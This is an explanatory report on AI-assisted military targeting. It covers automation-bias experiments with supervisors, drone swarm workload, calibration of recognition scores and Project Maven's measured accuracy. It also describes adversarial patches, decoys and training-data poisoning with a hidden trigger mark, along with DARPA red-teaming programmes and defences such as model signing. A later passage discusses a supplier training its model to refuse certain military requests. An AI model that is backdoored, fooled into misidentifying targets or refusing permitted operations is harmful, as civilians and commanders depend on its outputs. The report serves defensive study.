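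The participants mistakenly believed that the robot was skilled. In the second experiment they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although it had told them it was fallible. People who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often. A commander with a stuttering video feed and a high-confidence label on the screen is in much the same position, and may also have no record of how often the label has been wrong in such conditions.

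Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting procedures, and their participants were not soldiers. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes would kill children, and participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies". This suggests they took the task seriously, though simulated deaths are a weak substitute for real ones.

### Friend or foe in ten seconds

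In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with a task closer to military work. They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation that was presented as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. In some trials they received no recommendation.

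Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

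These figures do not measure mistakes, because half the advice was correct and some changes were improvements. Many participants also needed help, since on average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, even with no time limit.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough detail to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores,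 and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion by far the more common fault. If these figures are shares of all trials with AI advice, as the totals suggest, they are hard to accept as reported.

The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Yet they had identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice. The most likely explanation is that the paper counts every unchanged answer as a rejection, even when the cadet already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer may reflect confidence in the first choice rather than distrust of the machine.

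The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but in their statistical model neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Selection, motivation or the three years between the two surveys could also explain the difference.

People in the aircraft test seem to have resisted bad advice better than Holbrook's participants. They could compare the picture with a printed guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. The tasks and counting methods differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the earlier point that supervisors need their own evidence.

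### A machine that is usually right

In both the robot and the aircraft experiments, the adviser was wrong about half the time. A weapon that was wrong that often would never enter service, but the supervisor of a more accurate one would see so few errors that he would have little reason to keep checking. If a detector makes one wrong nomination in 200 and a supervisor sees 50 nominations a shift, he will see an error about once every four shifts. He could approve everything without looking and still be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

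A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Tests with an unreliable adviser may therefore underestimate how often a supervisor would miss a good detector's rare mistakes.

False alarms make people trust a system less. A crew that has just dismissed 49 of them has good reason to doubt the next nomination, even if it is the gun. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that distrust grows after people see a system fail, even one that is normally very reliable. A supervisor who trusted a detector too much after a month without apparent problems could therefore trust it too little after a morning of failures.

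Questionnaires are a poor way to find out which is happening. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets with robot or human advisers, several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none in the robot group wrote that they had followed the robot blindly. These comments describe what the cadets believed about their behaviour, rather than the behaviour itself. They also concern ethical advice, which people may judge differently from a label on a picture. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, used trust measures in a more realistic setting, live-fire exercises with armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Even in that setting, a commander would need a count of caught and missed errors alongside a trust score to predict unintended engagements.

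### Fire unless someone objects

A supervisor on the loop has to notice a mistake and stop it before the system acts. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell tested this arrangement with 12 people, most of them students or military personnel. Each supervised four simulated strike drones that flew themselves. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and the participant then had to prevent the attack.

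The experiment compared four levels of assistance, with three people at each. At the lowest level, participants read a table of times and fired the weapons themselves. The second level replaced the table with a coloured timeline, and the third added predictions of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant objected during a warning period of up to 30 seconds.

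People with the automatic system understood the current situation best, probably because they had fewer buttons to press. Yet they hit more cancelled targets than people at the two middle levels of automation. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as possible automation bias, in which the participants could see what was happening but did not check upcoming shots against the latest orders.

The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The participants who fired by hand also hit more cancelled targets than those at the middle levels, and they had no automatic firing to rely on. With three people in each group, the differences were not statistically significant. Still, the result is a reason not to count a veto as a safeguard until someone has measured how often people use it correctly.

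The experiment also produced one example of slow takeover, when an overloaded participant left a drone circling over a target for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following its plan. To take control of a drone, a supervisor first has to work out where it is, what it was doing and what has changed since he last looked, and the imagined drone's final approach may be over before he has finished.

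Loss of skill is harder to study. Cummings and Mitchell warn that high levels of automation can erode an operator's abilities, but their sessions lasted 30 minutes. To measure the effect, an army would have to test crews' manual identification before and after they had relied on software for months.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Engineers use "fan-out" to mean the number of robots that one person can supervise to a required standard. It varies with how much each robot needs from the person. In the Cummings and Mitchell experiment, participants could manage four drones when a session contained seven unexpected events, such as new threats or changed orders. With 13 events, some of them less than a minute apart, performance fell at every level of assistance. Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones, though the busy sessions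 also offered somewhat more chances to make this mistake, nominally three per person rather than two.

Overloaded participants coped in different ways. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets, while another tried to watch all four, missed six and sent a drone through a threatened area. People who received predictions of busy periods as an aid performed worst in the busy sessions, because they kept asking headquarters to postpone attacks that might cause trouble later and neglected their current tasks.

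Even a minor task can distract operators from controlling weapons. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004), 42 Navy participants monitored simulated Tomahawk missiles and redirected them in flight. The instructions repeatedly said that text messages were the lowest priority. Many participants still answered them when a missile needed a new target, and those who did tended to score lower overall. The correlation was modest, at about 0.29, and came from an unplanned analysis. It may partly reflect weaker operators who would have struggled anyway.

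Noticing a single vehicle becomes difficult in larger groups. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to name its colour. Small changes in swarm size between clips had little effect on accuracy. Participants did worse after an increase of eight drones, and better after a decrease of eight, than they did with a steady swarm of the same final size. They also reported that the work still felt demanding after a small reduction, as if the earlier effort had not worn off. A supervisor who receives eight extra drones from a colleague may therefore be least reliable just after the handover.

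In field tests, one person has supervised many more machines. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one "swarm commander" directed a mixed group of aerial drones and ground vehicles at US Army urban training sites. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, the commander chose a "play", much like a quarterback in American football, and made small adjustments while the vehicles handled their own movements. Every ten minutes the commander reported workload, stress and fatigue. In the final exercise, an algorithm also estimated workload from body sensor data.

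The commanders completed their missions with 100 vehicles. Adams and colleagues collected workload data over 12 shifts and judged the overall load manageable, although the estimates frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a field experiment by a second team in the same programme, designed to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

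These exercises are strong evidence that one person can direct a large swarm's movements. They are much weaker evidence about human approval of attacks, because an operator can choose a manoeuvre for 50 drones with one decision but needs 50 decisions to approve 50 targets. A commander can also complete a mission without noticing that one vehicle has misidentified something. A few minutes of overload may do little harm during a search, but the imagined drone would complete its whole final approach in less time than that. An army that quotes "one operator per hundred drones" should say whether the operator is directing movements or approving attacks.

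The control station can take on some of the operator's workload. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive ground control system of multiple-UAV operators in a simulated environment*, tested a station that adapts to its operator. Eye measurements suggested a lower workload, but mission success rose only from 88.4 to 90.4 per cent. A lower workload helps on a long shift, but it does not guarantee many more correct decisions.

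### When supervision improves the result

A supervisor can make a system worse as well as better. In a hypothetical example, a person identifies 75 per cent of objects correctly and a machine 85 per cent, with independent errors. They disagree on about a third of objects, and the accuracy of the final answers depends on how the person handles those disagreements.

| Supervisor | Accepts the machine's answer when it is right | Rejects it when it is wrong | Final accuracy |
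|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the machine | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Suspicious | 50% | 90% | 84.5% |
| Always follows the machine | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Discriminating | 80% | 70% | 88.6% |

The suspicious supervisor catches nine in ten of the machine's mistakes in these disagreements, but the supervisor and machine together are slightly less accurate than the machine alone. Only the discriminating supervisor improves on both. A commander might still prefer the suspicious supervisor if wrong strikes matter far more than missed ones.

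Horowitz and Kahn found that some people could tell good advice from bad. Participants with poor practice scores sometimes changed their answers in response to the algorithm. About half of these changes were improvements among those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most AI background. Since the algorithm was right only half the time, no better than chance, the second group must have had some ability to choose when to follow it. Their final answers were better than their first ones.

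### Remedies

A common proposal is to have supervisors make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, and they did much worse when the AI's prediction was wrong. The paper cites early evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide on their own before seeing the prediction.

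This order is not enough by itself, because Holbrook's participants always answered before the robot did and most of them still deferred to it. An initial judgement probably helps most when the person has evidence to base it on and can re-examine that evidence after a disagreement. Holbrook and colleagues suggest two further measures, a compulsory pause for thought and advice that appears only on request. Similar measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Drone crews have less time to pause during the final approach than people planning meals, so they would have to pause earlier, when they choose the target.

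Another remedy is to tell people how reliable the machine is. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in training. The matched civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. But the labels in this experiment were unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so the cadets gained nothing by heeding them. People who rely on test results can also be misled by results that no longer apply.

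A reliability estimate for each case could be more useful than a general label. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers of equal accuracy, one of which had learned to assess its own competence. People trusted that classifier more. Greater trust helps only if people reserve it for the cases the classifier gets right, so a buyer should ask for separate figures on how often people relied on correct and incorrect answers.

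To counter the supervisor's loss of vigilance, testers could occasionally insert a false nomination, check whether the supervisor rejects it, and then reveal it. The review by Lyell and Coiera indirectly supports this method, since people were less prone to automation bias when a system's accuracy varied. Testers could also use these planted errors to measure the supervisor's catch rate, which was only assumed in the earlier calculations. With the detector that errs once in 200 nominations, 50 shifts would produce only about 12 real mistakes, while two planted errors a shift would add 100. However, planted errors that are too easy to spot would make the supervisor look better than he is, and the system must reliably prevent a planted target from reaching a live weapon.

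Workload limits have to apply to the busiest minutes as well as the average shift. The experiment with four drones suggests that operators should be trained to hand some drones back, or send them home, before they lose track of all of them. Hunt and colleagues recommend adding drones in small steps where possible. Both measures require spare operators or drones that can safely wait, and a force under attack may not have either.

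None of these experiments included an opponent who learned from the results. The adviser's errors came from a random number generator or a script. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review of the field, warns that adversaries may manipulate information to exploit automation bias. An enemy who knows that crews approve any vehicle with a high score could build decoys that score highly. If crews lose patience after false alarms, the enemy could also cause many of them on purpose. Researchers could test this by letting a second group of soldiers control when and how the adviser fails, and paying them for every mistake the supervisors let through.

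## Tests of target-recognition models

An enemy can build a decoy that scores highly because the model computes the score by a fixed calculation on the picture. The model in the imagined drone receives each frame as a list of numbers, three per pixel, or about 1.2 million for a picture of 640 by 640 pixels. It multiplies, adds and transforms these numbers in many successive layers and ends with a raw score for each category it covers, such as "gun" or "lorry".

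Stadelmann and colleagues describe training as curve fitting on a huge scale. Engineers choose a formula with adjustable parameters, and a learning algorithm tunes them until the formula's outputs match the labels on the training pictures as closely as possible. The parameters then stay fixed, so a deployed model does not improve after an error until someone retrains it.

### From raw scores to a label

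A common formula converts the raw scores into final scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If category *i* has the raw score *zᵢ*, its final score is

*e*^*zᵢ* / (the sum of *e*^*zⱼ* over all categories *j*).

Suppose the model has three categories, and a picture of a gun produces raw scores of 4 for "gun", 1 for "tank" and 0 for "lorry". The final score for "gun" is 0.94. If the commander has set the attack threshold at 0.9, the software nominates the object as a target.

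The drone then passes over a haystack, which produces raw scores of 1, −2 and −3. These scores are much lower, but the gaps between them are the same, and the formula depends only on the gaps. The haystack therefore also scores 0.94 as a gun. The final score compares the categories with one another and does not measure how well the object fits any of them. Many detectors add a category for background, or a separate score for whether the box contains an object, and either would probably prevent this mistake. They help less with an object that resembles neither the targets nor the backgrounds in the training pictures.

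Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a curve fitted through 11 points. The curve follows the true line where the points are close together, but in a wide gap between two points it can be far from that line while still producing a value at every position.

A model's score gives the probability that a target nomination is correct only if the model has been calibrated. To check this, testers run the model on pictures with known contents, group its nominations by score, and count how many in each group are correct. In a calibrated model, about 90 per cent of the nominations that score 0.9 are correct. If only 70 per cent are, the model is overconfident, and a commander who accepts those nominations expecting one in ten to be wrong will find that three in ten are.

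One simple correction divides all the raw scores by the same number before converting them to final scores. Dividing the gun's raw scores by 2 lowers its final score from 0.94 to 0.74. The label stays the same, so the correction makes the model no better at recognising guns, but it makes the threshold correspond to how often the model is right. This holds only when conditions, including how common targets are, resemble those in the calibration pictures.

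### The Air Force's missile detector

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program that engineers tested with data from two sensors. The first sensor was aimed at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, and the second was used to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. In 2021 the American Major General Daniel Simpson said that, with data from the second sensor, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence in its answers was 90 per cent.

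Simpson blamed the training data. Calibrating the scores on images from the first sensor would not have helped, because they could have been accurate for that sensor and still wrong for the second. His account does not include the number of test images, so it is better evidence that this kind of failure happens than of how large it usually is.

The article also explains that armies find the problem hard to fix because they can't easily film Chinese or Russian missiles from every side, whereas a car company can send out more vehicles to film pedestrians from new angles. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images, but these cause another distribution shift if they differ from what the sensor records in the field.

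### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, has the longest public record of any military recognition programme. The earliest figures seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report of about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), reviewing Katrina Manson's book on the project in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time and that special operators at first disconnected the software.

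Two different accuracy figures could both be true if they measured different things. Suppose a video shows 100 real objects, and the software draws boxes around 80 of them and another 100 boxes around shadows and rocks. It has found 80 per cent of the objects, but 56 per cent of its boxes are wrong. A buyer given a single "accuracy" figure should ask which of the two it measures.

In later figures, success rates varied widely with the setting. Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. The software also performed poorly in Ukraine in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so close to 60 per cent of the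 time, or 30 per cent in snow, according to Bloomberg figures reported by the Kyiv Independent.

Maven was much faster than a person in one test, however. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Maven detected the man in under a second when the team ran the same video through it. The result is impressive, but the team chose a video in which the analyst had been slow. A fair comparison would also include videos in which an analyst was quick and the software missed someone.

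Public measurements since then mostly concern speed. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a US Army corps using Maven's targeting platform in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The platform also helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Neither figure measures how many of the software's detections were correct, and no accuracy rate for the current version appears to be public.

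The closest thing to a test result is the false-alarm count in *Point, click, destroy*. Long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 incorrect detections, and a person checking each for 20 seconds would need more than five and a half hours. Kraus reports that one officer described his own checking to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

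Target recognition has proved harder on board a drone than on a server. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones the United States is developing for the Pacific. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but developers delivered it late and had trouble fitting it to many kinds of drone. People in the programme told her they would accept more errors at sea, inside a zone that civilian ships had been given time to leave. There, detecting a ship might be enough. This argument depends on there being no civilians or friendly vessels in the zone, which the model cannot establish.

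### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

Snow and jungle cause recognition errors, and an enemy can also cause them deliberately with camouflage and decoys, the oldest methods, which still work against software. Camouflage covers the shapes and textures that raise a target's score, while a decoy reproduces them where there is no target. A commander who lowers the score threshold to find guns under netting will also accept more of the cheaper decoys, so an enemy gains by using camouflage and decoys together.

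An adversarial pattern is an image designed to make a model give a wrong answer, and it may look meaningless to a person. In an example from ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group), researchers placed pieces of tape on a stop sign, and a recognition system classified it with high confidence as a speed-limit sign. Attackers typically print such patterns as posters or stickers, according to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), and the patterns still work when the object or the sticker moves or turns.

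Similar attacks may be possible against radar. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) concerns synthetic aperture radar, which can make images through cloud and at night. Its patterns caused missed detections, false alarms and lower scores, and they worked on detectors with different designs. An army that attacks only when two different models agree would therefore be less protected than it might expect. However, the paper claims only that the patterns have potential for physical use.

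A pattern that fools a recognition model in an image file may fail on a vehicle, because paint fades, dust covers it, and the pattern may fill only a few pixels when seen from high altitude. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) addresses this move from image to vehicle for vehicles seen from the air. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of such attacks have taken place in laboratories where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

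An enemy at the front has less control over the scene but may obtain the same access. If the imagined drone crashes without exploding, enemy engineers may be able to copy the model from its chip and test patterns on it for weeks. Encryption can delay them, but an army that loses drones every day should probably assume that the enemy will eventually have its model.

ARI argues that people should stay in or on the loop because they can recognise attacks that algorithms cannot. This is plausible for a strange poster on a lorry's roof in clear video, but less so for a radar image, which few people can read unaided. And when a pattern hides a vehicle from the model, no box appears on the screen, so the supervisor has no nominated target to question.

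### Poisoned training data

An enemy can also tamper with the pictures or labels before training. ARI describes poisoned data that leads a model to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, or the reverse. In a subtler version, the model works normally until a particular mark appears in the picture. Ordinary tests will miss this because the test pictures don't contain the mark, so the model scores as well as one trained on clean data.

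Inspecting training data by hand gives only partial protection against poisoning. Training one Maven algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. If 1 per cent of those images were poisoned, an inspector who checked 200 at random would have an 87 per cent chance of drawing at least one poisoned image. If only ten were poisoned, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent. In either case, the inspector would still have to recognise the tampering.

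*AutoDetect* (2025) tests an automatic search for poisoned images in military object detection. The method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures, and treats a patch as suspicious if the network rebuilds it badly. The researchers tried three patches and propose testing a wider set in future work. They also propose comparing a poisoned model with one trained after the method has removed the poisoned images. They are unsure whether poisoning is a realistic threat to military detectors, partly because the field lacks large, representative datasets with physical patches.

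The threat still deserves attention, because an army that collects footage from hundreds of units and public sources gives an enemy many places to insert manipulated footage. Because of this uncertainty, however, nobody can yet compare the danger with that of ordinary distribution shift, which has already caused large, measured losses of accuracy.

### From GARD to SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on deliberate attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, responded to attacks that were becoming more complex and stronger against defences while requiring less knowledge of the target system. The programme produced a good set of public tools, which DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, lists as a virtual testbed for repeatable trials, a software toolbox of attacks and defences, and a collection of images for studying how physical patches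 affect object detectors. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that DARPA had passed new defences from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

These tools let developers test a model, but an attacker can also target a drone's sensors, data links or operator. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the later programme, SABER, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that research has been "overly focused on the model". SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack complete autonomous vehicles in realistic field conditions.

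The plan covers 24 months. After four months of preparation, the teams spend nine months on ground vehicles, with four exercises, and then repeat the process with drones. In a short final stage, they turn the lessons into written procedures. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the work in February 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

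DARPA's *SABER* page says that nobody has practically demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme is meant to fill this gap. The attacks may be too fragile to work in mud and smoke, or nobody may have tried hard enough in public, and an army cannot tell which from laboratory papers alone.

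### How a model earns trust

Building a trusted model starts with a record of its data. For the imagined drone, the record would list where, when and with which sensor each picture was taken, who labelled it, and who has changed it since. Such records are impossible if nobody keeps the data. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven's developers wanted to build a submarine detector but found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

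The record should also distinguish labels that a person created from labels that a person only approved. Maven's platform lets users validate the software's labels. If an officer approved labels in a hurry and developers trained new models on them, the training data would include the old model's mistakes.

The developer then has to protect the finished file. A program computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. The testing authority signs the hash with a secret key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key before it loads the model. This proves that the drone carries the file the authority signed, but a model poisoned before signing would also pass the check. The signature also has to cover the attack threshold and the code that prepares the pictures, because lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would alter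 the weapon's behaviour without changing the model.

Testers need to use the same model file that will run in flight, because developers often compress a model to fit a small chip, and the compressed version can make different mistakes from the original.

The test pictures must differ substantially from the training pictures. If developers randomly divide the frames of one video between training and testing, almost every test frame will closely match a training frame, and the score will be misleadingly high. A stricter test holds back whole places, seasons and sensors. For the imagined drone, that might mean training on summer footage from three districts and testing on November footage from a fourth. A red team with a full copy of the model should then try to fool it with camouflage, decoys and patterns, assuming that the enemy will have a copy too.

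Testers should check calibration separately for each condition that matters, such as snow, dusk and smoke. A model that is overconfident in snow and underconfident in sunshine can look well calibrated on average.

The model also needs a way to flag unfamiliar pictures. One method is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. If five networks score an object at 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.3 and 0.2, something in the picture is probably unlike their training data, and the software can withhold the nomination or refer the object to a person. Stadelmann and colleagues note that such methods often need much more computing power and expert setup, are often missing from existing systems, and cannot remove the underlying problem. A small drone may be unable to run five networks. The method is also weak against good decoys, because a convincing inflatable gun resembles the real guns in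 the networks' training data.

These results define the model's operating envelope. The software can enforce some of the limits itself, for example by blocking target nominations above the tested altitude or from an untested camera. A person has to notice when other limits are crossed, such as when an enemy starts using a new style of netting.

In 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, announced a pilot scheme to accredit recognition models. Its director told reporters that the scheme evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models, and how robust those procedures are (Via Satellite, 2024). According to MeriTalk, the scheme aims to set common criteria for accuracy, reliability and security. NGA has also ensured that its models can run on other machine-learning platforms. But a model that passed with one camera and one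 set of image-preparation software may behave differently with another, so accreditation should specify the model, camera and software together.

### Retraining overnight

Armies have a strong reason to skip some of these steps, because testing takes time. In early 2022 Maven's algorithms were poorly suited to Ukraine. According to Manson, the American team gathered more satellite images and pressed its contractors to retrain the models overnight. They trained the models on the long column of Russian tanks trying to reach Kyiv, and the software began to detect objects. If the team had waited for a full test, the model would not have been ready until after the column had gone.

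The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has invited companies to have their vision models validated in an accelerated 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. A team that retrained its model every night would produce 90 versions before the accreditors finished reviewing the first.

Keeping the old version is not necessarily safer, because once the enemy changes its equipment, the old model is also operating outside the conditions it was tested for. The commander has to choose between the old model, which has good evidence of how it performed under earlier conditions, and a new one with very little evidence of how it performs now.

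Developers can recover part of the evidence quickly by running each new version through a library of stored pictures. They should list every picture that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which takes minutes to compute, because a lower total number of errors can hide serious new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes 200 errors on 10,000 pictures and the new one makes 150. If 60 of those 150 errors are on ambulances that the old model recognised correctly, the new model should not be used with a weapon. The comparison cannot reveal errors on objects that are missing from the library.

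The threshold also needs rechecking after retraining, because retraining changes the scores. A threshold of 0.9 that allowed one error in ten last week may allow two in ten this week.

A sensible compromise is to give a retrained model more autonomy as it undergoes more testing. On the first day, it could run in the background beside the old model while analysts compare their outputs. It could then suggest targets to a person who can check them against another source of evidence, at first on only a few drones so that a flaw would not affect the whole force at once. Only a fully retested version would attack without human approval. This is slower than updating every drone overnight, and a force that is losing ground may not accept the delay. But most of the benefit in 2022 came from showing people where to look, which requires much less testing than letting the software choose what to hit.

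### Model cards

Test results are useful only if the people who buy and operate the weapon can find them. ARI wants Congress to require a standard model card for every military AI system before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would describe the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which testers validated the model, the conditions in which it is expected to perform worse, the failures testers found, and the uses for which it is not certified. It would be a contractual requirement, unlike the model cards that commercial developers publish voluntarily.

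A model card might have prevented some of Maven's early trouble. If it had stated that nearly all the training footage came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, the team in Ukraine would have had a warning before the first snowfall.

The proposal has some weaknesses. A card that a company completes before the contract will be out of date after the first retraining, so each signed version of the model needs its own card. The supplier also has a reason to understate the model's gaps, which is an argument for having someone else run the tests. A list of known failures would be valuable to an enemy, so the full card would have to be secret and the public would see little of it. Even a secret card would help an operator decide when to doubt the label on the screen.

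### The supplier's influence over its model

A model card records what a model does, but a buyer may also worry about what the supplier can make the model do. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, raised this concern. Until the dispute, Claude was the language model behind Maven's platform. It does not find targets in Maven's video, but Manson says it speeds up the steps that lead to a decision.

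According to CSIS, the conflict began when the Pentagon, while renegotiating a contract from July 2025, demanded a clause allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. It also wanted to remove terms it had previously accepted that restricted the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products they use in work for the department. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

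Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed early results, according to CSIS. Beyond the contract, the dispute raises the question of whether a supplier's ability to influence its model makes the supplier a security risk.

A supplier chooses a model's training data and can train the model to refuse certain requests. The buyer cannot get a complete list of those refusals by inspecting the finished model file. A refusal during an operation would be a reliability failure, whatever the supplier's motive. Signing and freezing the file would stop the supplier from changing it after delivery, but would not reveal behavior already trained into the model.

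The same reasoning applies to every company that trains a model, including those that accept "any lawful use", so it supports testing all suppliers more than it supports excluding one. Anthropic's restrictions were also in the contract, where the Pentagon could read them and plan around them, and a disagreement over terms is not evidence of tampering. The government can reply that a supplier willing to limit lawful military uses by contract might also limit them through training, and that the government should not have to wait for proof during a war.

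ARI supports the restriction on autonomous weapons because it concludes that current AI cannot be relied on to make lethal decisions without a person able to interrupt it. But it wants Congress to set that limit by law, which would bind every supplier and keep the matter out of contract negotiations.

The department's dependence on a single supplier made the dispute more damaging to both sides. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had relied on one AI vendor and that adding others to classified systems took a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. Any replacement for Claude will need its own tests, because results from one company's model do not carry over to another's.

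## Methods for checking sensor data and their trials

Even a well-tested model gives wrong answers when its input is false. Suppose the imagined drone sends back a video frame of a self-propelled gun, with a time and a map position attached. Before relying on the frame, the crew needs to know whether it came from that drone's camera, whether anyone has altered it, whether it is recent, and whether an enemy gun is really at that position. Most methods answer only one or two of these questions.

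| Method | What it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Source and alteration | Age of the data, and whether the scene is what it seems |
| Time stamp or random challenge | Freshness | Whether the scene is what it seems |
| Device attestation (a signed report on a device's software) | Source | What is in front of the lens |
| Authenticated satellite navigation | Source and alteration of satellite signals | Delayed copies of real signals, and jamming |
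| IFF | Whether a friendly transponder answers | The identity of anything that stays silent |
| Consistency checks and sensor voting | Match with the world | Slow errors, and errors that the sensors share |
| Terrain matching | Match with the world, for position only | Position over snow, water, darkness or changed ground |

### Signing video and telemetry

A drone can sign its data much as a testing authority signs a model file. A chip near the camera signs the hash of each frame with a secret key, and the ground station rejects any frame altered on the way. The same method works for telemetry, which consists of readings such as position, speed and battery charge.

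If a drone signs each video frame, one packet lost over the radio link changes the hash of the whole frame, and the receiving station would then reject a picture that a person could still use. Designers can sign smaller pieces, but this requires more signatures. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long. One per frame at 30 frames a second adds about 15 kilobits per second, less than 1 per cent of a two-megabit video stream, but the same signature more than doubles the size of a 40-byte telemetry message. Shorter tags, which both ends compute from a shared secret key, save bandwidth, but any station that can check such a tag can also forge one. Neither method works on the analogue video of many cheap FPV drones, because it contains no digital data to sign.

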